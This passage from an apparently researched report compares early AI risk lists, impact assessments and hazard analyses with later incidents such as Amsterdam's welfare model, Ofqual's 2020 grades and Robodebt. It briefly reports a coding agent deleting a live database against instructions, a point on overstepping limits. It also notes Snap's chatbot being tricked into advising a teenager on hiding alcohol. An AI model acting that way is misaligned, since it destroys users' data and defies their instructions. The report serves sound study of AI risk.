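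Several later harms fit the list badly, most commonly those involving images, voices and video. MIT attributes about half of reported incidents to systems that generate such media, and only 219 of the 499 incidents in Li and colleagues' sample involved text alone. In 2023, for example, students at a Spanish secondary school used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. Weidinger and colleagues wrote only about language models, so these harms should be coded as "outside the scope of the assessment". But the gap would have been serious for anyone relying on the list as a guide to generative AI in general.

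The 2021 list has no obvious place for an AI agent that destroys its own user's files. This omission is harder to excuse on grounds of scope, because most AI agents, which can operate other software through tools, run on language models. The risk would be coded "not imagined" for that list, though other researchers may well have thought of it. In July 2025, a coding agent at the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 92 failures of AI agents and other autonomous systems in which no attacker was involved.

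Some less dramatic incidents also fit the earlier lists poorly. Li and colleagues sorted their incidents into 41 kinds of harm and found only one that was missing from the earlier research they reviewed. They call it "overburdening ecosystems", and give the example of magazines that closed online submissions after AI-written stories overwhelmed the editors. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, found people grieving because a company had discontinued or changed their AI companion. The 2021 warning about trusting a humanlike system too much helps explain the attachment, but not the harm caused when the company withdraws or changes the product.

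### Sorting incidents into the forecasters' own categories

The evidence that the list covers incidents well is partly circular. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that MIT's domain categories extend Weidinger and colleagues' classification of language-model risks. Rao and colleagues and Allmendinger and colleagues used the MIT categories to sort incidents, and the AI Incident Database also uses them. If coders have to put every incident into a category derived from the forecast, nearly every incident will seem to have been forecast.

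Rao and colleagues also sorted developers' risks with a later version of DeepMind's scheme, which, like the original, has no category for system failures. GPT-4o put the risks that fit no category under "representation and toxicity", whose share was over 62%, compared with 44% under the MIT scheme. A reader who saw only the 62% would have concluded that developers worried mainly about bias and offensive content, when many were describing ordinary malfunctions.

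The MIT researchers added the missing category, which covers system safety, failures and limitations. The AI Incident Database lists 261 incidents under it, second only to the 283 under malicious use. Many of the 261 involve robots or cars, so they are not evidence against a forecast about language models. The database describes this classification as automatic and provisional.

Researchers can reduce the circularity by drawing the categories from the reports themselves. Rowe and colleagues, who mostly work at Google, did this with Reddit posts. They used a language model to find 575,000 posts about harm from AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and to build categories from them without an existing list. This produced 12 broad categories and 47 narrower ones.

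Two researchers then compared the Reddit categories with the MIT repository's 24 types of risk. They fully covered 13, partly covered eight and left out three. The three left out were abstract or concerned society as a whole, such as the welfare of AI systems and the centralisation of power. The Reddit categories also included harms that Rowe and colleagues could not find in the MIT list, such as unfair pay algorithms for delivery drivers and extra work caused by employers who adopted AI too early.

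Some of these differences are only in the level of detail. The MIT list already has a type for inequality and declining job quality, which could cover unfair pay for drivers. Grief over a lost companion is better evidence of a real gap in that list. The language model may also have learned the experts' categories in training. If so, the two lists are not fully independent.

### What the databases leave out

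Most incident records come from news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor finds incidents through a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. The monitor supplied 6,129 of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents matched to filings. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, also found that developers and users report too little.

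Sudden, visible events are the most likely to be recorded. Li and colleagues expect databases to overrepresent deepfakes, which are sensational and easy to understand, and to underrepresent unapproved use of AI at work, which employees have reason to hide. Both databases they used define an incident as a single event, so a gradual loss of skill among people who rely on AI will rarely appear. Sidhu and colleagues add that the companies running AI systems may be unable to detect harm spread thinly across many people.

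For the Amsterdam welfare model, such a record could miss an applicant who gave up because the process had become humiliating. That probably would not make the news, though an unannounced home visit might.

Social media can reveal some private harms that incident databases are unlikely to include. One Reddit user had confided intrusive thoughts to a chatbot and was terrified that the conversations would leak even after deleting the account. But posts record fears as well as events, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American. Rowe and colleagues checked a sample of the posts their language model had selected and found that about 30% were not about harm from AI, and the largest category was general frustration with the products.

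Incident records also leave out harms that someone prevented. Developers devote 44% of their warnings to discrimination and toxicity, which make up 27% of incidents. They may worry too much about these problems, or their worry may have led them to fix some before anyone was harmed. A record of near misses would help to distinguish these explanations. Sidhu and colleagues report that no system for recording near misses is widely used for AI, and that official definitions of an incident, including the OECD's and the EU's, mostly cover only harm that has occurred.

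Kumar and colleagues measured how much a catalogue's sources can affect its results. Their registry contains 487 records involving AI agents and similar systems. Actual harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records that began as real attacks or spontaneous failures, but in only five of the 285 that began as security researchers' reports or demonstrations. Among the 336 records where a generative system itself took the action, 24% involved actual harm. That share rose to 40% when they excluded records from the ten websites that had supplied the most, although the underlying risk was the same.

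Incident counts are weak evidence of how common a harm is, and comparing percentages from different lists is even less reliable. But a single well-documented incident is enough to show that a hazard is real, so an incident database can still show what a list of risks lacks. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 tests for AI agents. The tests all involve an attacker and cover three of the registry's twelve places where an agent can go wrong. That scope was reasonable because InjecAgent was designed to test attacks, but a team that relied on it alone would have left out all 92 of the registry's failures that happened without an attacker.

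## Impact assessments compared with what happened

An impact assessment describes one planned system, so a reader can check it against what that system later did. Courts, regulators and journalists have examined several assessments in detail, but most asked whether the assessor had done the job properly, not whether the forecasts came true.

### How a team makes an assessment

Assessors usually begin with the project's purpose, data and users. They then work out whom the system could affect, judge how serious each effect would be, and list measures to reduce it. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) point out that this often means comparing the project with an imagined world in which it never goes ahead.

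AI impact assessments have no standard form. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) identified 38 of them in a collection of 181 documents. Dutch public bodies often use IAMA, which Utrecht University developed in 2021 to guide a group discussion. It has eight questions about the system's purpose, 23 about the data and the algorithm, 19 about how staff will use it, and seven about human rights. Amsterdam completed an IAMA for Smart Check, but the city had begun designing the model in 2019, before IAMA existed, so that assessment can't date from the proposal stage.

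Canada's federal institutions must complete a questionnaire that produces a score for automated systems that make or support an administrative decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as any decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

### How Canada scores a system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the current rules. A department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and the total is the raw impact score. It also answers 41 questions about mitigation, worth up to 77 points. The department deducts 15% from the raw score only if it earns at least 62 mitigation points, which is 80% of the maximum.

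score percentage = (raw impact score, less any deduction) ÷ 169

A result of up to 25% puts the system at Level I (little to no impact), 26–50% at Level II (moderate), 51–75% at Level III (high) and more than 75% at Level IV (very high).

Amsterdam never filled in this form, but two people reading its 2019 proposal might have scored it roughly as follows. The maximum scores are official, and the other figures are illustrative estimates.

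| Risk area | Questions | Maximum | A city official | A Participation Council member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 9 | 16 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 4 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 20 | 36 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 56 (33%) | 97 (57%) |

The largest disagreement is about impact. The official assumes that a wrong flag leads to a short check that staff can easily reverse, while the council member has in mind a home visit and a month without money. Their scores put the same proposal at Level II and Level III, respectively.

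Mitigation points could hide that disagreement. If the city earned 62 of them, the council member's score would drop from 97 to about 82, or 49%, and both readers' scores would be in Level II. The city would earn the points for having measures such as an audit trail or a way to challenge decisions, whether or not they work. At the proposal stage, most of these measures would only be promised.

The level determines what a department must do next. At Levels III and IV, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), people must be involved at specific points and a human must make the final decision. Amsterdam already planned to have a human make the final decision, so the higher level would have changed less for Smart Check than for a fully automatic system.

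A team that doesn't know the answer to a question has to choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is particularly unsuitable for early forecasts because it makes a project look safer the less the team knows about it. If ten unknown answers would each have added three points of risk, the score would be 30 points, or 18 percentage points, too low, which is most of a level.

The score also can't be checked as a forecast, because "Level II" doesn't name a harm. A reviewer who wanted to measure coverage would have to use the written explanations, which can contain very little detail.

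### A completed form

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show how the department filled in an earlier version of the assessment. Canada's unemployment insurance programme has to recalculate about 300,000 claims a year when new information arrives. The department trained a model to predict whether each recalculation would raise, lower or not change a person's benefit, so that it could close the unchanged claims without an officer's review.

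The raw score was 30, which gave Level I. Eighteen of the 30 points came from questions about data, such as whether the system used personal information. The department answered "little to no impact" to all five questions about effects on rights, dignity, health, money and the environment, and each answer added one point. It also said that its clients were not particularly vulnerable and that the stakes were not very high, although the clients were people claiming unemployment benefits.

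The department used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to explain why the effects on rights and on dignity would be small. Its answer about money was more informative. It reported that the model identified unchanged claims with 90% accuracy, and that the worst outcome would be to close the claim of someone who was owed more. An auditor could check for this specific hazard by reopening a sample of closed claims. The department planned random manual checks of this kind, so it may already know whether this happened. But it already had a working model whose accuracy it could measure, unlike a team with only a proposal.

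The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes an earlier assessment of what appears to be the same project. It had a lower raw score, 27, but a higher level, Level II. If the percentage bands were the same, the maximum score must have increased between the two assessments. Comparing levels from different years is therefore unreliable.

### What the law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must describe the planned use, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out measures to reduce them. Britain kept almost the same rule after leaving the EU. Training a model on personal data is a use of that data, so the assessment may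 be due before any model exists.

The EU AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for some high-risk systems. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), who reviewed Dutch assessments for the interior ministry, list what it must contain:

- how the organisation will use the system;
- for how long and how often;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups;
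- how people will oversee the system;
- what the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, and they must finish the assessment before they first use the system. It was due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). European public bodies have therefore produced few, if any, assessments under this duty to compare with results.

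### Has anyone checked the forecasts?

No published study seems to have taken a set of algorithmic impact assessments and counted how many of the harms that later occurred were listed in them. Environmental auditors did this for building projects and mines decades ago, but AI researchers have so far studied whether assessments are complete, clear or fair to the people affected.

Blijden and colleagues examined 570 answers in ten completed IAMAs. Four of the ten were thorough. In the other six, many answers were incomplete or did not address the question, and often consisted of just a few keywords. The researchers could not tell from the documents whether the answers were true, so they checked only whether each answer fitted its question and whether the document was consistent. The ministry had invited dozens of organisations and only five supplied documents, so the average assessment may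 well be worse than these ten.

They also found that teams too often wrote from the organisation's point of view rather than that of the citizens it might affect. But every organisation they interviewed had held a serious ethical discussion because of the IAMA, even when the document was poor. This supports Katzman and colleagues' view that anticipation has value apart from its predictions, though nobody measured whether the discussions prevented any harm.

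*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to checking an assessment against outcomes. It compares the published assessment of a Canadian visa system with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The system sorts applications for temporary visas by complexity and can approve some applicants' eligibility automatically, but only an officer can refuse anyone. The immigration department rated the system at Level II overall and described its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

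The applicants described long waits and unexplained refusals. One was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth. The department had refused an earlier application for them to visit, and she was afraid that another refusal would hurt their chances later. Das and colleagues conclude that the assessment doesn't adequately capture the harm of waiting and uncertainty. They also note that only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long written answer, which left little room to describe these harms.

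This is a good reason to add waiting to the questionnaire, but it isn't evidence that the forecast was wrong. Only about 5% of the 3,227 posts were specifically about temporary visas, and people with a bad experience are more likely to post. Nobody can tell from a post whether the algorithm or an officer delayed an application. The system may even have shortened the average wait.

In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined all 409 entries in Canada's new public register of government AI. They found that the entries describe the technology but tend to leave out staff discretion, training and how departments deal with uncertainty. An outsider would need all three to work out why a forecast failed.

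Without a systematic study, the best evidence is individual cases. The five below show what written warnings contained and what people did with them. These cases became well known because something went wrong or someone sued, so they can't show how often assessments fail.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam prepared more carefully than most public bodies. It carried out impact assessments and bias tests, and it consulted widely. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also recorded its expectations, partly in its Algorithm Register entry, so it is unusually easy to check them.

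| What the city expected before the pilot | What happened in the pilot | Outcome code |
|---|---|---|
| The model would treat groups more equally than caseworkers did, on almost all sensitive characteristics | It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others | Foreseen but misjudged |
| It would cause fewer unnecessary investigations | It flagged more applicants | Foreseen but misjudged |
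| It would be better than staff at finding applications that needed investigation | It was about as good as caseworkers | Foreseen but misjudged |
| Staff might trust it too much, so the city would train them | No published result | None |

The city was optimistic because, in internal tests, the corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants had almost disappeared. But those tests used applications from 2021 and early 2022. Neither result held in the 2023 live pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 new applications. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could have fixed, but found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

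Correcting one bias also made another worse, by widening the gap in wrong flags between full-time parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned in a letter before the pilot that the correction might help migrants on average but still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off. The published data cover one characteristic at a time, so nobody can say whether his prediction came true.

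The Participation Council identified discrimination as a danger, and it was right that the project should stop. That may not make it a better forecaster than the officials and consultants. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have accepted such a system. If it would have objected to any fraud model, a city can learn little from its objection about which ones will fail.

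Given what the city had written down, "foreseen but misjudged" is a better code for the bias than "foreseen and contained". The monitoring still succeeded, because the city stopped the project even though it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and some of the team wanted another year to improve the model. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* concludes more harshly that the system failed despite all the effort. It did fail as a fraud detector, but the pilot served its purpose by ending a bad project.

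### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the British government cancelled the summer exams. To award grades without them, Ofqual, England's exams regulator, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. For larger groups, a statistical model then used the school's results from earlier years to calculate how many pupils should get each grade, and assigned the grades in rank order. For very small groups, teachers' predictions counted for more or decided the grade outright.

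Ofqual consulted the public in April, before it had settled on a model, and included an equality analysis. It considered research on whether teachers' predictions were biased against certain groups. It also proposed to ignore any upward trend in a school's results, so an improving school would be judged on its earlier results. In July the House of Commons Education Committee published *Getting the grades they've earned*, which warned that disadvantaged pupils could lose out and that pupils would find it too hard to appeal. The committee urged Ofqual to publish the model immediately so that others could examine it, but Ofqual did not publish the full details until results day.

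About 39% of the A-level grades released on 13 August were lower than teachers had predicted. The share of top grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives, partly because private schools have more small classes. After four days of protest, the government dropped the model and gave pupils their teachers' grades where these were higher.

Ofqual's analysis had found no evidence that the process introduced bias against particular groups of pupils. But a model that is fair to groups on average can still be very unfair to an individual. A brilliant pupil at a school where nobody had recently earned the top grade was unlikely to get it, however well she would have done in the exam. In September Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told the Education Committee that the regulator had been worried about such pupils. It had estimated that the problem affected about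 0.2% of grades and had relied on appeals to correct them.

The case is therefore "foreseen but misjudged", because Ofqual knew about the hazard but overestimated the remedy, as the mining companies did with their failed protective measures. The committee had identified the remedy's weakness a month before results day. Taylor gave his account after the event, so it is weaker evidence of what Ofqual expected than the consultation Ofqual published in April.

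Much of this could have been predicted from the proposal alone. Anyone who read that a school's past results would limit its pupils' grades could have worked out which pupils would lose out. The scale of the public anger was harder to predict.

### Facial recognition in South Wales

From 2017, South Wales Police scanned the faces of passers-by at public events and compared them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whose face the cameras had probably scanned twice in Cardiff, took the force to court. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three of five grounds.

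One concerned the force's data protection impact assessment. The force had recognised that scanning faces raised questions about the right to private life, but had concluded that it did not violate that right. The judges disagreed, because the rules left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. Because the assessment relied on that wrong conclusion, it had not properly assessed the risks or the measures needed to deal with them. The hazard to privacy was "foreseen but misjudged". A lower court had found the same assessment adequate a year earlier.

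The judges also found that the force had breached its duty to consider equality, because it had never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or with people from ethnic minorities. The manufacturer refused, for commercial reasons, to reveal its training data. The force pointed out that officers reviewed every match before acting on it, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for checking.

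No outcome code fits the possible racial bias, because nobody had shown that it existed. The court criticised the force for not finding out whether it did. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested a later version of the software and found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the settings the force used, though at more sensitive settings the software wrongly matched Black people more often. These results don't show how the 2017 version performed. A forecast that "the software may be biased" might have been wrong, but the force would still have needed to make it and test it.

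### Snap's chatbot

Snap released My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to paying Snapchat users in February 2023 and to everyone else that April. Many Snapchat users are teenagers. Snap warned at the launch that people could trick the chatbot into saying almost anything. In March Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, told My AI he was 15 and planning a birthday party, and it advised him on hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis.

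In a preliminary notice in October 2023, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the privacy risks before launch, particularly for children aged 13 to 17. Snap revised its assessment, and the ICO closed the investigation in May 2024, satisfied that the new version was much more thorough and that Snap had taken suitable measures.

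"Foreseen but misjudged" fits the harmful replies to teenagers best, since Snap expected bad answers but overestimated its safeguards. Fowler's test revealed a hazard, not a harm, and the ICO didn't try to count harms either. It compared Snap's successive assessments with what the law requires, and the later version had an advantage because Snap wrote it after months of watching people use the chatbot. A team can improve its forecast this way, but by then millions of people may have used the product.

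### Robodebt

The most important warning about Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no machine learning, came from legal advice rather than an impact assessment. To find overpayments, the scheme compared what people had told the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records. The law required the agency to work out entitlement fortnight by fortnight, but where it lacked fortnightly figures, the scheme spread a person's annual income evenly over the year.

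Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income is 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits. The system would calculate a debt, and she would have to find old payslips to prove she owed nothing.

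In late 2014, while Australia's Robodebt scheme was still a proposal, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that using averaged income to calculate debts would not comply with the law. A royal commission found in 2023 that the proposal went to the Cabinet in 2015 without that warning. The government began a pilot that year and expanded the scheme in 2016. It claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million before conceding in 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. It later repaid the money.

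This case is the clearest example of "foreseen but not acted on", and the best evidence among the five cases that an accurate forecast is possible before anyone builds anything. The lawyers needed only the proposal and the law, and anyone could have found the arithmetic error by hand. A more sophisticated forecasting method would not have helped, because the people who had the forecast did not pass it on.

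### Reviews of research proposals

Some universities and conferences ask researchers for a much lighter assessment. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review is one of the few reviews that take place at the proposal stage. Since 2020, researchers who want certain AI grants at Stanford have had to submit a statement describing how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel of academics from several fields reads the statement, sometimes asks for changes, and has to be satisfied before the university releases the money.

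*Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) covers the first year, when the panel reviewed 41 proposals. In a survey, 58% of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced their project's design, and all respondents were willing to go through it again. That is encouraging, since a design is easy to change before the work begins. But these are the researchers' own opinions, given soon after a panel had approved their funding. Nobody has followed the projects to see which of the predicted harms occurred.

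In 2020, the NeurIPS conference required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact. They wrote these statements after finishing the research, often after training a model, but before anyone had used the work in a product. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examined 300 statements and found that they varied greatly in how specific they were and how certain they sounded. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) found that authors tended to say more about benefits than about harms. In 2021, the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist.

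Neither study checked whether the predictions came true, which would have been difficult. An author who writes that a method for recognising faces "could enable surveillance" gives no date, place or probability. Thousands of later systems may use the method in part, and someone would have to decide how much of the surveillance to attribute to one paper. The Stanford statements would be easier to check because each concerns a single project with a budget and an end date.

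### Impacts that stand in for harms

Metcalf and colleagues make a more basic criticism of impact assessments. They argue that assessors measure "impacts", convenient substitutes that an organisation can define and count, instead of the harm itself. An environmental assessor, for example, estimates how much a factory will pollute a river, but may never measure whether people fall ill or can no longer swim there. A substitute is useful as long as it follows the harm closely, but an organisation can meet its target for the impact while the harm continues.

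Amsterdam's bias test measured the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because the city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was a thoughtful choice, and closer to the harm than most statistics, but it counted a quick phone call the same as an unannounced home visit. The result would also be perfect if needless investigations harassed every group equally. The Canadian insurance form was even further from measuring harm, because most of its points depended on features of the data and very few on what would happen to a claimant.

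Metcalf and colleagues also want someone outside the project to have the power to demand changes. Developers usually assess themselves, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) notes that Canada's system relies on self-assessment too. Researchers at Data & Society worked on an assessment in San José, California, and concluded in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that an assessment can't stop a system by itself. They also concluded that organisations often respond more to political backlash and legal liability than to concerns residents have put on record. Robodebt fits that description, since the government gave way in court, years after its own lawyers had warned it.

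The best defence of impact assessments is that even a poor written record makes later checking possible. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an early description of the tool, mentions a more self-interested advantage, that the record can serve as evidence of due diligence and so limit an organisation's liability. But the same record can be used against the organisation. The judges in the South Wales case could find the flaw in the force's reasoning because the force had written its reasoning down, and the Royal Commission could establish who had known about the legal problem because the advice was still on file.

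This reply is right, but it holds only if the record is specific and people outside the organisation can read it. The Canadian visa assessment refers repeatedly to documents on bias testing and data quality that the public can't see. Publication can also come too late. Canadian departments should complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, but the rules require them to publish only the final results. Some publish earlier. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, for an AI assistant meant to clear a backlog of pay cases, dates from the design phase. If every department had to publish both versions, researchers could compare what officials expected of a proposal with what they knew once they had built the system, and then with what the system did.

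## Hazard analysis of AI designs, and the accidents and recalls that followed

An assessor who knows whom a system could harm still has to work out how. Safety engineers call this hazard analysis. With failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they do it one part or step at a time. In the early 2000s, the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed treating safety as a property of the whole system, one that depends on how people, software and equipment control one another. Leveson and John Thomas later built system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) on that idea.

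The change of approach matters for software because an accident can happen while every part works as intended. *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) describes a controller that shuts down a nuclear reactor whenever the pressure passes a threshold. During start-up, operators expect and accept pressure above the threshold, but the controller shuts the reactor down anyway. No component has failed, so an analyst who lists only component failures could easily miss the problem.

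### The four steps of STPA

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, illustrate the first step with a firm that is repairing a roof. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Analysts list the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. For the roofers, the loss is a worker's life and the hazard is a fall from a steep, bare edge. The analysts also draw a boundary around what they can change. The firm can put a fence on this roof but not on the neighbour's.
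2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a program. It sends instructions, called control actions, and receives feedback. It also has a "process model", meaning its picture of the situation, which may be wrong.
3. They look for unsafe control actions. For each action, they ask what happens if nobody takes it, if someone takes it in the wrong circumstances, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, and if it stops too soon or lasts too long.
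4. They write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely, and turn them into safety requirements.

Analysts using STPA do not estimate likelihoods, so they avoid the arithmetic problems of FMEA's priority numbers. But the list they end up with is not ranked by what to fix first.

### One unsafe control action in the welfare proposal

For Amsterdam's Smart Check in 2019, one loss would be an eligible applicant falling into debt or losing her home. A hazard that could lead to this loss is the city withholding money from someone entitled to it. The control structure would include the managers who set the model's threshold, the model, the officer who checks a flag, the investigator, the department that decides, and the applicant.

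Suppose the first officer can put an application on hold while the investigator looks into it. The questions in step 3 then give four possibilities:

| Question about the hold | Unsafe version |
|---|---|
| Not taken | The officer lets through an application that conceals savings, and the city pays someone who is not entitled |
| Taken in the wrong circumstances | The officer puts an eligible applicant on hold because of a wrong flag |
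| Wrong time or order | The officer imposes the hold just before the first payment, which the applicant has already promised to her landlord |
| Wrong duration | The hold stays in place after the investigator has found nothing wrong |

A full description of an unsafe control action includes the controller, the action, the way it goes wrong, the circumstances and the hazard. The full description for the last row is "The officer keeps an application on hold for too long after the investigator has found nothing wrong, so the city withholds money from an eligible applicant."

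In step 4, the analysts ask why a reasonable officer would do this. Perhaps the investigator reports only to the department that makes the decision, so the officer never learns the result. Or the officer may believe that the software lifts the hold automatically. Both scenarios lead to the requirement that a hold expire after ten working days unless the officer renews it and gives a reason.

An analyst could have written all this before anyone trained a model, because it depends only on who has authority and who receives information.

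### What a design on paper can support

In *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a review for Finland's nuclear safety research programme, Teikari (2014) writes that FMEA and similar methods work better on finished designs, while STPA is easier to apply during design. Starting early also helps because a team can usually replace a component more easily than it can change who reports to whom.

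But the analysis can only be as good as the diagram. Teikari warns that drawing the control structure may be difficult when analysts lack experience or the design keeps changing, and both are common in AI projects. The diagram may also leave out the system's development. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, such as self-driving cars and ships. Only two modelled the development process as well as the system's operation. The other 29 would not have examined how a team collected its data or trained its model, where many of a model's faults begin.

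A diagram of Smart Check that began with the first live application would have had the same gap. It would have omitted the officials whose decisions in earlier years about which people to investigate became the training data.

### First impressions from AI companies

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues asked 30 people who assess or manage the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies what they thought of FMEA and STPA. The interviewer explained each method for about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the participant for ten minutes.

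The practitioners liked the structure of both methods, since their own procedures varied from project to project. They noticed that FMEA gave them no systematic way to think about how people and a model interact. STPA provides one, but one ethicist warned that its diagrams replace social life with insufficient proxies. Several participants did not see how either method could work for a system with many uses or no particular use, such as a large language model. This is a serious objection, because an analyst cannot identify the controllers without knowing the setting.

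One researcher said that nobody could tell whether some future risks were 10% or 90% likely. If so, a likelihood score in an early FMEA is little more than a guess. Rismani and colleagues add that neither method can settle whether a technology should exist. For example, an analyst could make gender-guessing software slightly safer without answering the objection that software shouldn't guess people's gender at all.

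These were first impressions from people with no background in safety engineering. They help explain why companies might not adopt the methods, but they are not evidence of how many hazards the methods would find.

### Analysing an image generator without its model

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, then tried both methods on a text-to-image tool, without assuming what type of model it contained. They analysed three stages separately: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters that block unsafe prompts and images, and a film-maker's use of the tool to draw storyboards.

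| Stage | Failures listed with FMEA | Unsafe control actions listed with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a film-maker | 11 | 9 |

The lists overlap, and the researchers put the total at more than 50 hazards and failures. Some were familiar, such as filters that let sexual images into the training data. Others were new as far as the researchers knew. For example, a filter meant to remove foreign languages might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the tool could serve artists from those groups badly. The researchers found this problem with both methods.

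Two of the hazards that appeared only in the STPA results concerned communication inside the company. The team responsible for ethical requirements might send them too late for the product team to add the necessary filters. The product team might also never see what the output filter was blocking, and so set the wrong limits on the model.

Part of this advantage comes from the diagrams the analysts drew. Their FMEA chart of data preparation had six filtering steps but none in which one team hands its requirements to another. With that step, they could have listed "requirements arrive late" as a failure. The STPA diagram showed both teams as controllers, so the question of lateness came up automatically.

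The hospital studies suggest that this prompt is valuable. Of the 22 incidents that the lung radiotherapy and antibiotic teams failed to list, at least 16 were delays or omissions by staff. With STPA, the teams would have had to consider whether each action on their diagram might be taken too late or not at all. They might still have left the relevant action off the diagram or dismissed the possibility, and nobody has repeated those analyses with STPA to find out.

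The comparison of methods in the image study is imperfect because the same researcher led all six analyses, which took 10 to 12 hours each, and could carry ideas from one method to the other. The researchers also knew more than they would have learned from a proposal. They had run workshops with 15 artists, interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such models, and read a published description of one model's training data, and image generators were already in public use.

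Earlier papers and news reports independently confirmed only the familiar hazards. The researchers did not follow a product to see whether late requirements or an overly strict language filter caused any harm, and they acknowledge that predictions of failures that have not yet happened are hard to validate.

*From Silos to Systems* offers a better chance to check a hazard analysis against later events, because two of its three cases were still in development. One is a Dutch system meant to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies, and the other is a Canadian system that would choose insulin doses for people with diabetes. Rismani and colleagues found that the steps of STPA worked for both systems and for the third case, an image generator, but needed adapting to opaque models and complex outputs. If hospitals or patients start using either system, researchers could compare what goes wrong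 with the earlier analysis. Such an analysis can take a lot of contact with a project. For the insulin system, the lead author met the project's researchers every month for eight months.

### When a list of hazards costs two dollars

Companies often object that STPA takes too long. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to speed it up for an app that recommends hiking trails. The model helped them identify 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and then 1,159 hazards in a few minutes, for under two dollars. With human supervision, it merged the hazards into 50.

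Some of the 50 items would be worth a developer's attention, such as recommending a trail in dangerous conditions or through an ecologically sensitive area. Others are closer to missing features, such as "System lacks a centralized dashboard", which could be listed for almost any app. The losses include "lack of personalization", and a team that counts every disappointment as a loss will get a very long list. Hong and colleagues leave developers to judge which items matter, and did not check the list against complaints or accidents.

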